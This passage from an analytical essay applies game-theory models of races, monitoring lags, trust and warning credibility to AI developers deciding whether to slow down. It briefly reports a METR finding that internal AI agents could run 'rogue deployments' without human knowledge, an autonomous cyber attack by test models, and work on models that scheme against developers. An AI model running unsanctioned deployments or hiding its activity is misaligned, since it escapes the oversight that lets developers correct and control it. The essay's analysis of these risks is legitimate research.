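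A minor public event can end the wait suddenly, even if it carries no information about the shares. Suppose all the traders who have known about the overpricing for some time notice the event. If each expects the others to sell, each wants to sell too, and the price may collapse. The event has to be a surprise. If traders knew the date in advance, each would try to sell just before it, and in the model a known date changes nothing. Traders must also agree on which events count, and they could ignore them all. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that American trade figures moved the market in the 1980s, while in the late 1990s traders ignored those figures and reacted to statements by Alan Greenspan, then head of the central bank.

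If too few traders sell after an event, the overpricing continues and everyone learns that it began more recently than they had feared. Even traders who had sold earlier then buy back in for a while. When the event is a sudden price drop, too little selling also makes traders more reluctant to sell after the next drop, particularly if it comes soon.

### A laboratory test

In *Clock Games*, Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008) adapted this model to small groups and tested it on 192 students at Berkeley. Six players each held one unit of an asset whose price rose by 2% about every half second. In each of these periods, the asset's true value had a 1% chance of ceasing to grow. Once it stopped growing, each player received a message, at a random time, that the price was above the true value. The round ended when three players had sold. Those three got the price at which they sold, and the other three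 got only the true value. Each session had 45 rounds, with players reshuffled after every round, and the analysis used the last 25.

Each session followed one of three designs. In the baseline, the messages arrived over 90 periods and players could not see each other sell. The compressed design shortened this to 50 periods. The observable design kept the 90 periods but announced every sale. The table gives the predicted figure first and the measured average second, in periods.

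| | Baseline | Compressed | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of overpricing to the third sale | 62 / 43 | 26 / 26 | 28 / 32 |
| First seller's wait after the message | 23 / 7.0 | 5 / 4.0 | 14 / 6.6 |
| Third seller's wait after the message | 23 / 12.3 | 5 / 6.7 | – |
| Gap between first and second sale | 13 / 23.5 | 7 / 18.6 | 1 / 4.2 |
| Gap between second and third sale | 13 / 15.5 | 7 / 8.7 | 1 / 1.9 |

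Players did wait after learning that the price was too high, and they waited longer when the messages were more spread out. The measured waits are too short because they leave out players who had not yet sold when the round ended. Corrected statistically for this, the average wait is about 17 periods in the baseline and 11 in the compressed version, where the messages were closer together. When players could see sales, they rushed to follow the first seller, though not quite as fast as the theory predicts. By then they all knew that the price was too high, and only two places were left at the high price.

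Other predictions failed. Announcing sales should have made the first seller move sooner, but it made no significant difference. Some players sold before they had received any message, and in more than a tenth of the baseline and observable rounds, three players had sold before the asset became overpriced. Players also waited less after the message if the price had already been rising for a long time, although the theory predicted no such effect. *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments* reports similar experiments in which players again waited less than predicted, especially when they decided in real time rather than committing to a selling time in advance. A model in which players grow more anxious after the message reproduces this pattern.

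For six players, three of whom must sell, Brunnermeier and Morgan's formula gives the 23-period wait in the table, compared with 19.5 periods for countless small traders in the same situation, so having only a handful of developers doesn't guarantee a short wait. But these students were playing for about $15 in a game that rewards selling early, and the incentives in the 2026 experiments on AI races are closer to those developers face.

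### Why developers may wait longer than traders

Like traders, developers gain by continuing while the others continue, and a developer that stops alone risks the fate of the Tiger fund. But a trader does best by selling just before the crowd, which brings the collapse closer for everyone else. In the two-developer example, the developer that slows first gets the worst payoff, while its restraint makes the other safer. Traders eventually sell because they fear that others will sell first, but developers have no similar fear to make them stop waiting.

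Suppose that two developers earn the example's payoffs anew in each period, find the danger at different times, and can't see each other's pace. Suppose also that both plan to slow down a fixed time after their own discovery. When one is due to slow down, the chance that its rival has already done so is about 50%, however long they planned to wait, because either could have found the danger first. A developer in the second column of the example's table needs a chance of only one in three, so it can slow down as soon as it finds the danger.

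Halfway between the two columns, however, a developer needs a chance of 80%. If all discovery dates within the spread are equally likely, it would then do best to slow later than its rival by about 37% of the spread. Its rival would like to be later by the same amount. Both cannot be later, so neither slows until the danger has grown enough for a 50% chance to be sufficient, four-fifths of the way from the first column to the second. Abreu and Brunnermeier mention an earlier model by Stephen Morris, also with unsynchronized clocks, in which the parties want to move together, as these developers do.

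The prediction that a wider spread means a longer wait therefore holds only for some developers. For those that need a chance above 50%, any spread can block a slowdown, and a wider one is no worse. For the others, the spread determines how long it takes until the last developer has found the danger and slowed. This could matter most for evaluation results, since developers may reach the same dangerous capability months apart, whereas they all learn of a highly visible incident, such as the one in July 2026, at almost the same time.

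The idea that a minor event can trigger a collective move also needs changing. Suppose two developers will each slow only if they see at least an 80% chance that the other will too, and they plan to slow on a certain date if they have found the danger by then. A developer that found it only the day before thinks there is about a 50% chance that its rival has found it too, so it does not slow. One that found it slightly earlier must then allow for a rival that found it too late to take part, and the same doubt extends to earlier and earlier discoveries. These developers need more than a date; they need an event that also shows each of them that the other has seen the danger. If such an event occurs and nobody slows, the traders' experience suggests that the next one will have less effect, because everyone has seen that the others were not ready to move.

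Developers should also show some tendency to slow down at around the same time. When one developer slows, its decision is evidence of danger and makes restraint more worthwhile for its rivals, so they could follow if they can confirm that it has really slowed. They have no reason to rush after it as the students did, because they are not competing for a few good places at the exit.

Developers can also partly undo a decision to slow. Chamley shows that, in the investment model, the benefit of waiting equals the expected value of being able to undo the decision after bad news. If the decision could be undone without loss, waiting would have no benefit. A developer can restart a training run but may not recover the months, customers or researchers it has lost, so being able to restart should weaken this reason to wait but not remove it.

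Reversibility can have the opposite effect when each party's payoff depends on the others. Kováč and Steiner (2013), in *Reversibility in Dynamic Coordination Problems*, study a joint project with an early and a late stage, in which people who join can leave between the two. The option to leave makes success more likely if early participation raises the payoff in the late stage, but less likely if the early payoff depends on how many people stay. A joint slowdown could fit either case. Safety research done in its first months might keep its value even if some developers later resumed racing, in which case the option to leave would make the slowdown easier to start. But if early restraint benefits a developer only when rivals keep it up, each developer has more reason not to join at the start when the others can easily resume racing.

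## Seeing whether a rival has slowed, and trusting that it will

A developer that will slow down only if its rival does must either find out what the rival is doing or act on trust. Fudenberg and Koh study both possibilities in two 2026 papers, *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Both papers model AI companies, so their results are directly about developers. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

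*Racing to Ruin* models two equal developers that improve their technology at full speed until each decides to stop for good. As long as at least one continues, a disaster may permanently end both developers' profits. The chance of disaster at any moment depends only on the more advanced technology, so a developer cannot reduce the danger by stopping while its rival continues. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and each keeps earning from the technology it has.

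### How far two developers go when they can see each other

Suppose a developer's yearly profit is exp(αx − βy), where x is the number of years it has spent developing and y is the number its rival has spent. Profit grows at a rate of α per year of the developer's own progress and shrinks at a rate of β per year of its rival's. Let λ be the hazard rate and r the rate at which the developer discounts future profits.

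If the rival has stopped, a developer that also stops now will earn its current profit π forever, which is worth P = π/r. If it continues for a short time dt and then stops, it expects

π dt + (1 − (r + λ)dt)(1 + α dt)P ≈ P + (α − λ)P dt

The profit earned during the extra time offsets the discounting, which leaves two effects. Future profit grows by the proportion α dt, but it is lost entirely with probability λ dt. Continuing raises expected profit while α is larger than λ, so the developer should stop when α, the proportional gain from its own progress, falls to the hazard rate λ.

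In one example, α = 0.20, β = 0.14 and the yearly hazard is 0.02 + 0.06t, where t is the number of years since the race began. The hazard reaches 0.20 after three years, by which time the cumulative chance of disaster is 28%.

If each developer can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past three years. Suppose both are still racing at that point and one stops. The other sees that its rival's technology is no longer advancing. Its own gain from further progress no longer exceeds the hazard, so it stops too. Each developer therefore knows that it can end the race, and the danger with it, by stopping. Continuing would not be worth the risk even in the best case, where its rival's technology stays where it is. The same reasoning works for more than two developers, because each one that stops can count on the rest to follow.

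They do not stop earlier either, although both would gain if they did. When both continue, each developer's profit grows at only α − β, or 0.06 a year, because the rival's progress cancels most of the gain from its own. Their joint profit would therefore be highest if both stopped when the hazard reached 0.06, after eight months. The table gives the value to each developer in multiples of its starting yearly profit, with r set at 10%.

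| Both stop after | Yearly hazard by then | Chance of disaster by then | Value to each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0.02 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 8 months | 0.06 | 2.6% | 10.1 |
| 3 years | 0.20 | 28% | 8.9 |

Both developers would have done better to stop on the first day than to race for three years. But if one stops at eight months, the other still gains 20% a year from its own progress and continues to the three-year mark. The developer that stopped then faces the same danger and ends up with 37% less profit than if it had kept up. Between eight months and three years, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. After three years, each wants to stop if the other does, so the problem becomes matching the other's choice.

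The example also shows how a shared warning can leave the pace unchanged even when all developers believe it and can see what the others are doing. Suppose that after one year both developers learn that the hazard is 0.03 higher than they thought. It will then reach 0.20 at two and a half years instead of three, so the incentive to stay ahead is enough to keep them racing for another year and a half after the warning.

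The stopping date is exact in this example because a developer's proportional gain from progress does not depend on how advanced its rival is. In other markets, Fudenberg and Koh can only give a range. It runs from the date at which a developer would stop if its rival had never made any progress to the date at which it would stop if its rival were equally advanced but made no further progress. In one of their examples, developers compete for shares of a market. If each always gets half, they stop after 1.0 units of time. If a lead of one unit wins 73% of the market, they stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5. Competition for position can therefore prolong a race substantially, even when developers can see their rivals' progress perfectly.

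### When a stop takes time to notice

Now suppose there is a monitoring lag of random length before a developer learns that its rival has stopped. Until then, it can't tell whether the rival is still racing or has stopped. A developer that stops first loses profit during the lag as its rival progresses, and the danger continues because the rival is still racing.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard already high enough that both developers want a joint stop. Their values are λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1. If a unit of time is a year, a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster within the year. The next table gives the value of each course of action in multiples of current yearly profit, for three average lags.

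| What happens | 20-year lag | 2-year lag | 1-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| The rival has already stopped, and the developer stops when it finds out | 2.3 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| The developer stops first, and the rival stops when it finds out | 1.1 | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The developer stops and the rival never does | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

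With a 20-year lag, stopping first is worth less to a developer than racing forever. If each developer expects the other to race until it hears of a stop, neither stops, and disaster is eventually certain. A joint stop would be worth more than eight times as much to each of them as racing forever. Developers can get stuck in this way whenever the average lag is longer than (λ − α + β)/(rα), which is 15 years here.

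That is far longer than any developer could plausibly hide a halt. With the milder values of the earlier example and a hazard that leveled off at 0.25 a year, the lag would have to exceed nine and a half years. Shorter lags matter only if developers are very impatient. In the table's example, a developer that discounts the future at 100% a year, perhaps because it may run out of money, would race on if its rival took more than 18 months to notice that it had stopped. So when each developer is sure that its rival would follow, a monitoring lag of a few months should not keep them racing forever.

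The lag in seeing that a rival has stopped can still prolong the race. The second row of the table is always better than the third, so each developer would rather stop second. Fudenberg and Koh compare the result to a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other gives in first. The delay is limited because outlasting a rival brings only the extra profit earned until the news arrives, which is little when news is fast, while every month of joint racing leaves both worse off. They prove that if detection is fast enough, developers overshoot the point where they would have stopped if they could see each other stop immediately, by an average time of the same order as the lag. With the milder values, their formula limits this overshoot to about nine weeks when news takes a week on average, and to about a year when it takes a month. These are upper limits across all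 equilibria, so the typical overshoot may be shorter.

### Doubting that the rival would ever stop

So far we have assumed that each developer knows its rival would follow if it stopped. Suppose instead that each believes its rival is rational in this sense with probability p, and will never stop with probability 1 − p. Fudenberg and Koh call the second type "crazy," but a sane developer would act the same way if it did not believe in the danger or if its government would not let it stop. At Davos, Amodei was confident that Hassabis would follow if he stopped, but not that competitors in China would.

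Two rational developers could still both stop on a known date, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. The values for a two-year lag show what each option requires.

When the date for stopping is known, a developer can stop then or secretly keep racing until it learns that its rival has stopped. If the rival is rational, stopping on the date is worth 10.0 and waiting to check is worth 5.5. If the rival never stops, stopping is worth 0.74 and racing on is worth 1.18. Stopping on the date is therefore better only if the probability that the rival is rational is at least about 9%. Stopping first is harder to justify, because even a rational rival takes two years on average to respond. It is worth 3.2 if the rival is rational and 0.74 if not, while racing forever is worth 1.18, so stopping first is better only if that probability is at least about 17%.

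This creates three zones:

- **Low trust, below 9%.** Developers race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are in fact rational.
- **Middle trust, from 9% to 17%.** Both a joint stop and endless racing are possible. Neither developer would go first, so the outcome depends on whether they expect to stop together.
- **High trust, above 17%.** A developer would go first rather than race forever, so endless racing between two rational developers becomes rare. Its probability is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If p is 50%, that is about 4%.

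These thresholds look low because the assumed danger is extreme and a developer has little to lose by trying to end it. Less alarming dangers require more trust. With the milder values, a hazard of 0.25 and a one-year lag, developers race to disaster in every equilibrium if p is below 26%, compared with 11% for the extreme danger at the same lag.

Monitoring and trust can replace each other only up to a point. In the extreme example, a developer will not slow down first if news takes more than 15 years to arrive, however much it trusts its rival. Even if news were instant, the developer would need to believe there was at least about a 5% chance that its rival is rational, or 18% with the milder values, before it would slow down first.

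Developers' statements suggest that trust is an obstacle. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that developers did not pause because none could be confident that the others would follow. It quotes Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause, which include that each developer verify "that the others have actually stopped." This condition is sensible if all developers stop on an agreed date and then check, with the right to resume if others have not stopped. If each developer required proof before stopping, they would all wait for someone else to stop first.

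### How faster detection can make things worse

Faster detection helps a developer that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it also means that a developer loses less by continuing to race on an agreed stopping date until it confirms that its rival has stopped. When trust is low, this second effect can make a joint stop fail before detection is fast enough for anyone to stop first.

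Suppose p is 8.3% in the extreme example. The table shows the expected value of each choice, again in multiples of current yearly profit. The first two columns of values apply if a rational rival stops on the agreed date, and the third applies if it waits for news.

| Average lag | Stop on the agreed date | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
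| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a three-year lag, a joint stop can hold because checking takes too long to be worth it. With a one-year lag, each developer would rather check, so neither stops on the date. Going first is still worse than racing, and every equilibrium leads to disaster. With a six-month lag, going first is better than racing forever. In this example, better monitoring does harm when it shortens the lag from three years to one, but helps when it shortens the lag to six months.

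At these values, faster detection can do this kind of damage only while the average lag is longer than about 13 months. With the milder values, the lag has to be longer than about four years. If developers would notice a rival's halt within a few months, as seems likely for a halt that affected hundreds of researchers, faster detection should only help.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if rational developers learn instantly when a rival stops, but don't fully trust each other to stop, they can be sure of stopping only if one leads and the other follows. If they set a shared date, each would prefer to wait a moment and check that the other had stopped. Developers with good monitoring may therefore gain more from agreeing who goes first than from agreeing on a date, although each would rather be the follower, as in Chamley's investment example.

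### If the danger outlasts the race

These results assume that the danger ends when both developers stop. It might not, for example if thieves have already stolen a dangerous model. Fudenberg and Koh consider this case in an earlier version of *Racing to Ruin*. If the hazard stays at whatever level it has reached, stopping no longer removes it, and the only cost of further progress is the additional hazard. A developer with a stopped rival then gains from a little more progress as long as

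α > λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. A danger that is severe but no longer growing makes the right-hand side zero, so it cannot stop the race. A higher hazard also makes the right-hand side smaller, which favors continuing. Developers that already live with a large risk have less future profit left to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as having nothing left to lose.

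In the three-year example, with α = 0.20, λ′ = 0.06 and r = 0.10, a little more progress is now worthwhile only when the hazard is above 0.20, rather than below 0.20 as in the original version. Developers could therefore respond in opposite ways to the same alarming evidence, depending on whether they think stopping would make them safe.

If each racing developer adds to the danger, one that stops makes racing safer for the others, who may then continue for longer. Fudenberg and Koh show that this effect has a limit when developers can see each other. All of them stop by the time the danger from one developer racing alone would be enough to make it stop.

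### When developers can change speed

A permanent stop is also an unusual choice, since developers can slow down a little, or pause and later resume. If stopping is reversible, the three-year limit no longer holds, because a developer that stops has not committed to staying stopped. The threat to resume could keep both developers racing for longer, but it could also enforce an earlier stop.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each developer choose any speed from zero to full at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed share g of full speed, whatever the developers do. Danger arises only when the leading developer's capabilities are ahead of safety, so two developers that stay level with safety run no risk. The danger grows, or at least does not shrink, as the lead over safety widens, and pausing does not remove it until safety has caught up.

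Consider two developers that start level with safety, and suppose that going past it brings a constant yearly hazard λ. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β), and each developer's future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current yearly profit. If both race, their profits grow faster but may end in disaster, so the value is 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

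Below this level, racing is the only equilibrium. Developers earn more there if they all race than if they all pace, so they face no dilemma, even if the public would prefer that they slow down.

A second threshold is at λ = (1 − g)α. Suppose a developer is slightly ahead of its rival, level with safety, and certain that the rival will race. If it slows briefly to the pace of safety, it gives up growth at a rate of (1 − g)α and avoids a hazard of λ. Above the second threshold, slowing is worthwhile even though the rival is catching up, so pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. Between the two thresholds, both are equilibria.

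One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses α = 0.20, β = 0.10 and r = 0.30, with safety research at half of full speed and ten years as the unit of time. With these values, racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is below 5% a year, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is above 10%. If the hazard grows gradually instead of jumping to a fixed level, the same thresholds apply to the constant hazard that would make racing equally unattractive.

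One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows why developers keep racing in the middle range. The leader is level with safety and a year of full-speed progress ahead of its rival. The hazard would grow by 6.4 percentage points for each year of progress beyond safety, which is equivalent to a constant hazard of 9%. If the leader races, its future is worth 3.45 times its current yearly profit. If it slows to the pace of safety, the rival catches up in two years. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader joins in, slowing is worth 3.40, slightly less than racing at once. But if the rival also keeps to the pace of safety from then on, slowing is worth 3.70. The leader should slow if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will do so too.

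In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to give up its lead. It waits while the rival races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader will not wait if safety is too far behind, because it would lose too much growth and be in danger for too long. The longer developers race before anyone tries to slow down, the harder slowing down can become, so a delay after a warning could be self-reinforcing.

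On the other hand, being able to resume racing helps developers sustain restraint. Suppose both developers pace, and each will race forever if the other ever stops pacing. Pacing can then last whenever it is worth at least as much to them as racing, provided the hazard never exceeds the second threshold. In the model with permanent stops, by contrast, the developers keep racing for more than two years after a joint stop would have been better for both. Reversibility could also tempt developers not to join a slowdown, as in Kováč and Steiner's model, but the partners in that model cannot punish someone who leaves.

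### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Developers might still race even if safety research moved almost as fast as capabilities. They would give up very little growth by pacing, so racing would gain them little, but racing would also put them ahead of safety more slowly, so the danger would take longer to build up.

The next table uses the same values and a hazard that grows steadily with the distance beyond safety. It shows how many percentage points the yearly hazard rises for each year of full-speed progress beyond safety.

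| Speed of safety research | Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard grows by at least | Racing is an equilibrium if it grows by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of full speed | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 90% of full speed | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Almost full speed | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Faster safety research makes restraint more likely. If the hazard grows by 6 points, racing is an equilibrium when safety research moves at half speed but not when it moves at 90% of full speed. If the hazard grows by 3 points, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close safety research comes to full speed. At that growth rate, developers who expect each other to race will keep racing, and they need different expectations more than faster safety research.

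This result depends on the danger building up gradually. If a fixed hazard appeared as soon as developers passed the safety line, both thresholds would fall toward zero as the safe speed approached full speed, and racing would eventually stop being an equilibrium.

### Hidden progress inside a company

Developers' most capable models are often unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only when a developer deploys them, after a fixed lag. A developer that has promised to pace can secretly race during that lag. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheater already has a lead that the rival cannot close, since both are now moving at full speed. If safety moves at half of full speed and the lag is a year, the lead equals six months of full-speed progress.

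Whether the threat of a race still deters cheating depends on the danger. The table gives the longest lag at which pacing can last, using the same values and assuming a constant hazard beyond safety.

| Yearly hazard beyond safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | any |

Hidden progress is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. A lag of several months could rule out an agreement at a hazard of 5.5%, but makes no difference at 7%. This suggests a strong enough warning can partly make up for poor transparency, because it makes the race that would follow any cheating more frightening.

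As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh propose an outside evaluator who works inside a company and reports on its models before deployment. The evaluation group METR has already done a limited version of this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of risks from AI agents that they used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the group had access to all four companies' most capable internal models and to information about how they were used.

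The pilot shows that rival developers will let the same outsider look at unreleased models, but it does not yet provide the monitoring that a pacing agreement would need. The study covered four weeks ending on March 16, and METR published it on May 19, so readers learned about the models two months late. It also assessed risk rather than checking whether anyone had kept a promise to slow down.

METR found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," in which they would run without human knowledge. This conflicts with the assumption that capabilities become dangerous only when a developer deploys them publicly. If internal models are already dangerous, a cheater takes on the danger before it earns any extra profit, which makes cheating less attractive. But the cheater also exposes its rival to a danger the rival cannot see. A hidden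 model may also help its developer build the next one faster, so the secret lead could be larger than in the theory, where every developer has the same top speed.

### What the two models leave out

Both papers concentrate on two equal developers. Real developers differ in money, computing power and distance from the frontier, and a weaker one may see a rival's pause as its only chance to catch up. The results on slow detection and doubt apply only to pairs of developers.

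The developers in these models care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends that profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted the harm to everyone else. Several leaders say they do count it, but how much weight they give it is unknown, so the thresholds above could be too high for some developers.

When both racing and pacing are equilibria, the theory also cannot predict which one will occur. It shows that developers used to racing could keep racing after a warning, but not how or when they would switch to pacing.

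Finally, both developers know the exact hazard rate. A warning in such a model would raise the rate for both at once. Neither has a private signal about the danger, so a developer that keeps racing reveals nothing about what it has found, and neither has to persuade the other that a threat is real. In practice, a developer may be the only one to have seen a dangerous result, and its rivals may suspect it of exaggerating to slow them down.

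## Private warnings and whether rivals believe them

A developer tests its models before it releases them, so it may find a danger months before its rivals see any sign of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can hide progress before deployment, but not knowledge of the danger. A developer with a private signal about the danger itself has to decide whether to act on it and whether to tell its rivals. If it tells them, they have to decide whether to believe the warning.

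*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two AI developers, each with a private early warning system. Each developer chooses whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. According to the abstract, developers afraid of losing their position in the race set their thresholds for action so high that even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action. The abstract also reports that a developer can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing its own selectively to make a warning look more severe. The abstract states these results only in words, so the calculations below are illustrations based on the earlier example with two developers.

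### How fear of falling behind raises the threshold

The paper calls the first result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. For example, a piece of iron can stay magnetic after the magnet that magnetized it is gone.

Suppose the second column of payoffs in the earlier example applies if the danger is real, and the first column applies if it is not. A developer that thinks its rival will slow with probability p should then slow if it thinks the probability that the danger is real is at least (3 − 2p)/(2 + p).

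| Chance that the rival slows | Probability of danger at which the developer slows |
|---|---|
| 90% | 41% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 40% | 92% |
| 20% | none is high enough |

Suppose the evidence convinces both developers that there is a 67% chance of real danger. If they have been pacing together and each is 90% sure that the other will continue, they keep pacing, but if they have been racing for years and each sees only a 40% chance that the other will slow down, they keep racing. The same warning can be strong enough to sustain a slowdown but too weak to start one. While they race, neither gets any reason to trust the other more, so the threshold for slowing down stays the same.

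Developers are even slower to respond when the evidence is private. A developer that alone has seen an alarming result has little reason to expect its rival to slow down, so it may never reach its own threshold for slowing down. It can lower that threshold only by convincing the rival of the danger.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models how "warning shots," limited disasters that might frighten everyone into cooperating, affect a race to artificial general intelligence in which the loser gets almost nothing. A warning shot makes the players think a catastrophe would be worse, but each is still under pressure to deploy first. If players rate their own chances above their rivals', the warning speeds up the race. It slows the race only if it is severe enough to change the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to impose liability for damage. This result depends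 heavily on the assumption that second place is worth almost nothing.

### Why a rival discounts a warning

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. A developer has a test that raises an alarm 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. If the developer runs the test once and would publish the result either way, an alarm should raise the rival's estimate to 67%.

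But the developer could run ten tests of this quality and publish only one that raised an alarm. If there is no danger and the tests err independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will give a false alarm. A rival that knows this should raise its estimate only to 28%. If just one of the ten tests raised an alarm, the full results would be strong evidence that there is no danger.

The rival usually can't see how many tests the developer ran. The next table shows how much this matters. Its last column uses the same payoffs as before.

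| What the rival believes about the testing | Its estimate of the danger after an alarm | How sure it must be that the other developer will slow |
|---|---|---|
| One test, published whatever the result | 67% | 63% |
| One test or ten, equally likely | 37% | 95% |
| Ten tests, with one alarm picked out | 28% | it races regardless |

The middle row applies even to a developer that ran one test and reported it honestly. Its report loses most of its persuasive power because others might have cherry-picked their results. They might even have done so in good faith, since safety researchers frightened by a finding may show the most striking example because they want people to take it seriously.

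According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself, probably because such a rival would catch most exaggerations. In the first column of payoffs, where there is no danger, a developer that races on gains two points if a false warning makes the rival slow down. If the developer would lose three points when caught, lying benefits it only if the rival would catch fewer than 40% of false warnings. If it would lose only half a point, the rival has to catch at least 80% to deter it. A rival that is good enough at checking can also trust warnings it cannot fully check.

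This suggests that a developer with an alarming result should also share the test, so that rivals can run it on their own models. The paper also examines whether current early warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. It offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about models that scheme against their developers.

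The July 2026 incident was unusually easy to believe because rivals did not have to take OpenAI's word that an attack had happened. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported the break-in a week before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* (2026). Rivals still had to rely on OpenAI for much of the information about what happened inside its test environment, and experts disagreed about what the incident meant. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to talk of models "going rogue" because OpenAI had assigned them a hacking task and given them the tools for it.

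### When a warning also reveals a capability

By admitting this, OpenAI also told rivals that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a similar case in September, when OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and raised serious unsolved safety questions about AI that helps to build its successors. Two days later, it revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Rivals that followed both announcements had a reason to slow down because OpenAI was worried, but they may also have had a reason to speed up because it had made so much progress.

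*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is the classic analysis of evidence about capability. It models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

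A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and each team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

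| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When the teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The leader cuts safety until the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own to overtake. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, so disaster is most likely when both are weak. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both are weak falls faster than the chance of a close race.

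The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that more information increases the danger. A race in which developers know no one's capabilities, not even their own, is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but developers cannot return to that ignorance. When developers already know their own strength, learning a rival's can make the race safer, as in the third row, where enmity is low and capability matters less.

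The result also depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a chance of winning that rises with a team's lead:

P(i wins) = exp(m kᵢ) / (exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ))

In the model, a side's chance of winning depends on its capability minus its safety, and on m, the decisiveness of the race. If two sides are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% when m is 1, to 65% when m is 6 and to 88% when m is 20. The model describes two states racing for a dangerous military technology, so it applies to companies only by analogy.

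In this model, a side that learns it is far behind or far ahead has less reason to take risks, while a side that learns the race is close has more. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9) and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this knowledge as a danger only in highly decisive races. But at m = 6, giving up a tenth of all possible safety raises a side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, and an AI race could plausibly be that decisive.

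Two cases from the Cold War illustrate these effects. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The United States could not check this, believed it was behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration in a close race, and the Americans sped up in response. Both examples fit the model but do not test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it. The missile case still suggests that if developers make a capability sound more frightening than it is, rivals might believe them and race harder.

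Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as progress becomes faster and more predictable. They cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, much later than Amodei estimated at Davos. By their indicator, openness about capabilities has probably become riskier since they wrote. It also seems likely that the loser of an AI race could cause a disaster through carelessness, as the winner could. They find that this makes a race more dangerous, because each side then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness.

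In both models, every team knows exactly how its safety level affects the chance of disaster, so neither covers evidence about the danger itself. They give a developer no reason to hide, for example, a finding that a training method produces deceptive AI systems, but they do give it a reason to leave out of its warning how capable its system is and how it was built. Leaving out those details is easy enough when the warning is about a training failure, but much harder when the capability is the danger, as with hacking or bioweapons.

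### Coordinated pausing

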